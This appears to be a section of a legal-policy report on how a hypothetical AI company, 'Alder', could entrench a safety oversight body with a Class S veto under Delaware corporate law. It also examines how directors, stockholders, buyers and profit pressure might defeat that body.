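### A hostile chief executive or board

Acting alone, the founder cannot abolish the body in any of these forms, but could order staff to release a model the body had blocked. The committee would then need the rest of the board to discipline the founder. The nonprofit, the trustees or the experts could ask the Court of Chancery for an injunction if they heard about the release in time.

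Six hostile directors are a much greater danger to the committee, because they can dissolve it at one meeting without telling anyone outside the board. As long as Alder is private, only stockholders who together hold at least 2 million shares could sue the directors for neglecting its public benefit, and the suit would probably fail.

The same six directors cannot remove the Class S veto on their own. They would have to propose an amendment to the certificate, win more than half of the ordinary votes and then get the consent of the Class S holder. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* gives a class of stock this separate vote when an amendment would harm its "powers, preferences, or special rights". The veto is protected only if it is one of those rights. According to the law firm Morris James, the Delaware Supreme Court held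 in 2024 that stockholders' right to sue was not a "power" of their class. If Alder's certificate let an outside body block releases without making this a right of the Class S share, the holder might have no separate vote on deleting that provision.

The trust is harder to change than the nonprofit, because Alder, all five trustees and the enforcer must agree to rewrite the trust agreement, while three of the nonprofit's directors could change its purpose or dissolve it. But in either form, three members could give up the veto without changing the body itself. Three can normally decide how to vote the Class S share, so they could approve an amendment that cancels its rights. The trust's enforcer could sue the trustees for betraying the trust's purpose, but would have to show more than bad judgment. A careful drafter would require all five members to approve any vote that weakens the share,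 and in the trust's case the enforcer too.

Alder could also try to buy the veto by offering the nonprofit, say, $1 billion for safety research in return for the Class S share. Three directors might sincerely believe that the money would do more good than the veto. OpenAI's 2024 plan would similarly have left its nonprofit with wealth instead of control. The attorney general could challenge the sale. If the trustees accepted a similar offer, the enforcer would be the only independent person with a clear right to object.

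The contractual panel can hold the six directors to their promise until the contract expires. Ending the contract early by agreement requires the consent of Alder and all five experts. In its last year, though, the directors can wait for it to expire, and no one can sue them for not renewing it.

### Hostile stockholders and a buyer

Suppose the holders of 80 million ordinary shares want to get rid of the body. If it is a committee, they need only a simple majority to replace the directors, and the new board can then dissolve the committee. Staggered terms would slow them down, because they would normally have to win two annual elections to fill six of the 11 seats.

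Even all 100 million ordinary votes cannot remove the Class S veto by amendment, but a merger could remove it. Under the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*, the board and a majority of the voting stock can approve a merger agreement that rewrites the whole certificate and turns any share into cash. The basic merger rule does not give each class a separate vote. The stockholders could therefore elect a friendly board, which would set up an empty company, merge Alder with it and pay one dollar for the Class S share. The nonprofit or the trust would still exist, but it would lose its veto. A buyer could do the same in an ordinary takeover.

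The certificate can close this route by requiring the Class S holder's approval for any change to its rights, "whether by amendment, merger, conversion or otherwise". The clause also works against a faster kind of takeover, in which a buyer acquires most of a listed company's stock and then completes the merger without a stockholder vote. To skip the vote, the buyer must have acquired enough of each class to have won any vote that the certificate requires, so it would need the single Class S share.

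The nonprofit has a small extra protection because Alder is a public benefit corporation (PBC). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* bars a nonprofit nonstock corporation from merging with a PBC, so Alder itself cannot absorb the nonprofit.

A buyer would inherit the panel's contract along with Alder's other obligations. But the merger agreement could defeat the contract by adding a contrary rule to the certificate, just as an ordinary amendment could.

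| | Board committee | Nonprofit with Class S share | Trust with Class S share | Contractual panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the chief executive end it alone? | No | No | No | No |
| Can six hostile directors end it? | Yes, with one vote | No | No | Only by waiting for the contract to expire |
| Can 80 percent of the ordinary stock end it? | Yes, in two steps: replace the board, which then dissolves it | They can cancel the veto in two steps: replace the board, then merge | Same as the nonprofit | Yes, in two steps: replace the board, then amend the certificate |
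| Can a buyer end it? | Yes, by replacing the board | It can cancel the veto by merger | Same as the nonprofit | Yes, by rewriting the certificate |
| Whose consent does Alder need if the share has a vote on mergers? | Not applicable; the board alone decides | The board, the stockholders and three of the nonprofit's directors | The board, the stockholders and three trustees | Not applicable; the board and stockholders decide |
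| Who could sue? | Large stockholders, with little chance of success | The nonprofit against Alder; the attorney general against the nonprofit's directors | The trustees against Alder; the enforcer against the trustees | The experts against Alder |

### Moving the models out of reach

Alder could bypass the body without abolishing it by licensing a blocked model to another company, which would then release it. The Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* requires a stockholder vote only when a company disposes of all or substantially all of its assets. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, courts ask whether the assets are "quantitatively vital" to the company, and whether the deal is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. A license for one model out of several would probably not require a vote.

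Stockholders also do not vote when a company moves assets to a subsidiary it wholly owns, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Alder could therefore put all its models in a subsidiary whose certificate contains no veto. To prevent this, the veto has to cover any transfer or license of a model's weights and any release by a subsidiary, and Alder must promise to put the same rule in each subsidiary's certificate. The committee's resolution and the panel's contract need equally broad wording.

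Alder's board could also place a new parent company above Alder without a stockholder vote. The Class S share has some protection, because the new parent must have an identical certificate and give each stockholder an equivalent share. Any action by Alder that already required its stockholders' approval would also require the approval of the parent's stockholders, so the drafter should write the veto as a vote of the Class S stockholder. The panel's contract would still bind Alder but might not cover models that the new parent develops.

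Debt can provide a way around the Class S holder that a drafter could easily overlook. Suppose Alder borrows $5 billion, pledges its models as security and fails to repay. In a 2022 case about the company Stream TV, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors could not transfer all of an insolvent company's assets without the stockholders' approval, as Stradley Ronon's *Shareholder Approval Is Required Under Delaware Law* explains. Morris James adds that the court enforced a class vote. But under the current statute, a lender can take pledged assets without a stockholder vote. A clause adopted since August 2023 that requires such a vote covers this case only if it expressly says so. Few lenders would accept security that they might never be able to collect, so it is more practical to give the Class S holder a say before Alder pledges its models.

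Alder could also leave Delaware by converting into a company under another state's law, which section 266 allows if a majority of the outstanding voting shares approve (text from the legal database Counsel Stack). Moving abroad used to require the agreement of every stockholder, including those without votes, so the holder of one Class S share could have stopped it. Amendments in 2023 reduced the requirement to a majority of the voting power, according to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2023). They also clarified that the plan for a conversion can specify what happens to each class of stock. The word "conversion" in the Class S clause therefore matters as much as "merger". The panel's contract would survive a move, but section 122(18) is Delaware law and might no longer support it.

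New shares cannot dilute a veto, but issuing more Class S shares can change who controls it. If the certificate authorized 100 Class S shares and the nonprofit held only one, Alder's board could issue the other 99 to an ally. The certificate should therefore authorize exactly one Class S share. By default, the holder then has a separate vote on any increase in that number, although a badly drafted certificate can remove that vote.

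### Leaving the body without members, information or money

Suppose three of the five members resign. On the committee, a quorum is a majority of the directors still serving on it, so the other two can continue, but the full board decides who joins them. The nonprofit's two remaining directors are too few for an ordinary quorum, but they can still appoint replacements, as can the two remaining trustees. How the panel replaces its members depends on its contract. If Alder has to agree to each new expert, it can keep rejecting candidates until nobody is left.

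The wording of the veto determines what happens when all the seats are empty. Alder cannot release a model if the body objects, so the body can't block a release when it has no members. If Alder instead needed the body's approval, it could release nothing until someone filled the seats. The company would then have a strong reason to find members quickly, but members could stop all releases by resigning. Having a court or university fill any seat left empty for 60 days would limit both problems. Anthropic's trust had one of its board seats empty for months in 2026, while the chief executive could break ties.

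The committee has the best access to information, because its members can inspect Alder's records as directors. The nonprofit and the trustees can inspect some records as stockholders, but that right mostly covers formal documents such as minutes and financial statements, not a model's test results, so they need a right to notice. The certificate could require Alder to deliver complete test results 30 days before a release, with the 30 days starting only when the body confirms that nothing is missing. The panel needs the same term in its contract. The notice right should also cover planned mergers, loans and transfers, since a veto over these is useless if its holder learns of them afterward.

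Even the committee will see only what managers have written down. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* protects misled committee members from liability, but it doesn't block a model they approved by mistake.

If the body costs $4 million a year and Alder pays annually, Alder can in effect close it within a year by not paying. Paying $20 million at the start funds it for about five years, as Meta's advance funding did for the Oversight Board. Only the nonprofit and the trust are well suited to holding such a fund. The board sets committee members' pay, and the experts would need a third party to hold the money in escrow. Whoever holds the fund should set some aside for lawyers, because the body will need them most when Alder has stopped cooperating.

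### The argument against entrenchment

These clauses protect a bad body as well as a good one. Alder's body might misread a test and block a safe model that hospitals need. A competitor might secretly pay three of its members. If nobody can remove the members, Alder and the public have to accept the body's decisions.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, make this case against what they call "self-appointed mission guardians". Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, since they have no financial reason to pursue the mission and face constant pressure from founders, investors and staff. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much, because they don't answer to investors or share investors' losses. They identify three firms whose guardians could override investors, and count two, Ben & Jerry's and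 OpenAI, as failures for both the investors and the mission. They expect future companies to copy the third, Anthropic, whose original trust agreement gave stockholders a failsafe.

Three firms are a small sample to generalize from. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI also lost their disputes, so these cases are better evidence that a poorly prepared confrontation can backfire than that entrenched bodies cannot be corrected. Harm to investors is also an odd test for a safety body, which exists partly to stop some profitable releases. Still, a safety body can make honest mistakes, and an arrangement that could never correct them would be hard to defend.

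### Testing the safeguards on Alder

A supermajority failsafe would let the holders of 80 percent of Alder's ordinary stock dismiss the five members. If the body did its job and blocked a profitable but dangerous model, nearly every stockholder would have a financial reason to vote for dismissal. But if the founding chief executive had captured the body, their 21 percent of the stock would be enough to block the dismissal.

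Alder's board could also manipulate the count. Suppose investors who want to keep the body hold 25 million shares, or 25 percent of the votes, which is enough to block an 80 percent vote. If the board issues the 30 million spare shares to an ally, their portion falls to about 19 percent, and the other side can reach 80 percent. Counting only shares that the same person has held for two years would prevent this. The failsafe would also be safer if it let stockholders replace members but not remove the veto, and if dismissals took effect only after six months. Stockholders could then get rid of a bad body, but not in time to release the model whose veto had angered them.

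Fixed terms change a body's membership too slowly to reverse a mistaken decision quickly. If one member's term ends each year, replacing a majority takes three years. Members who choose their own successors may also choose people who think as they do, so an outsider should make at least some of the appointments.

Court supervision works well against corruption. A judge could remove a trustee who took money from a competitor, if the enforcer brought the evidence, and the attorney general could act against the nonprofit's directors. But a judge is unlikely to overrule members who made an honest mistake about a model's safety, so court supervision doesn't solve the problem in the hospital example. The committee and the panel have no equivalent supervisor.

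A sunset clause would end the body after, say, ten years unless the stockholders renewed it. Members who wanted to stay would have a reason to avoid angering stockholders in year nine, and Alder's models might be far more dangerous by then. A better rule would keep the body in place unless both the stockholders and an independent outsider agreed to end it.

Unlike these safeguards, the matching-majority override that Schuett and colleagues suggest for contracts deals well with a single wrong decision. If three of Alder's five members block a model, 60 percent of the directors must vote to release it, which means seven of 11. If all five members block it, all 11 directors must agree. The six hostile directors could not release the model in either case. An override leaves the body in place, and a divided body is easier to override than a united one. But a board that the founder fully controlled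 could override every decision, so this safeguard suits a company whose directors have some independence.

### Whether profit pressure defeats these structures

A well-drafted veto may still fail if everyone the company depends on wants the model released. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, takes its title from a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use for the way public companies gradually abandon social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers a high price for a company because it plans to run the business less responsibly. A small stockholder may dislike the plan but sells anyway, knowing that one sale will not decide the outcome. An owner of 1,000 Alder shares, for example, has only one of every 100,000 votes. Directors who fear such a bid drop the commitments themselves.

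The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people by limiting the power of ordinary investors while giving equity to employees and technology suppliers, whom it calls "superstakeholders". These groups profit from growth as investors do, and can also cripple the company by leaving or cutting off its computing power. OpenAI's staff had a great deal of money at stake when they threatened to leave after the board fired Altman. Outside investors considered valuing the company's equity at zero after the firing. In February 2024, three months after his return, a sale of employees' shares valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

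The Class S share would not help Alder in the same situation. If most of its researchers threatened to join a competitor unless the body approved a model, all four forms would be equally exposed. But the chapter describes its account of what happened inside OpenAI as speculation, and employees may simply have been loyal to Altman. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 despite its commercial pressures, so such pressures do not always determine the outcome.

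Pressure can also take the form of a reorganization rather than a revolt, as with OpenAI's 2024 plan to end its nonprofit's control. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, notes that critics of the plan called on the attorneys general to intervene. This gives Alder a reason to prefer a form with an outside supervisor, since its own board, stockholders and staff might all support such a change.

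*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers two financial remedies. One is to give employees more shares after three years if the company has met its safety goals and avoided accidents. Someone would have to assess this fairly, and according to the chapter, an outside body like Anthropic's trust would be the most trustworthy choice. But some harm might appear only long after the company had handed out the shares.

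The company could also sell low-interest debt that converts into stock if the company abandons its mission. If abolishing the oversight body converted Alder's debt into 25 million new shares, the existing stockholders' ownership would fall from 100 to 80 percent, giving even selfish stockholders a reason to keep the body. The chapter's main objection is that startups can't find enough lenders who will accept a low return for a good cause. This is less of an obstacle for a company like Anthropic, which can now sell securities to the public.

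Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School doubts that corporate governance alone can ensure AI safety. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, his December 2023 article on the OpenAI crisis shows how inadequate traditional governance mechanisms are for AI. Board Agenda quotes his conclusion that good governance can help "in the transitional phase" but that governments should quickly take up their role in AI safety. In November 2026, he joined Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast about what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts with profit.

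Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to fire Altman, reached a similar view from experience. In an article that Time quotes, they warned that self-regulation without external oversight "will end up unenforceable", especially under the pressure of immense profits.

If a private oversight body vetoed a model, Alder's staff could threaten to leave for a competitor that could release a similar one. Moving would not get around the decision if a regulator could block dangerous models at every company. Without such a regulator, the body's power depends partly on whether Alder's staff and suppliers would accept a costly delay.
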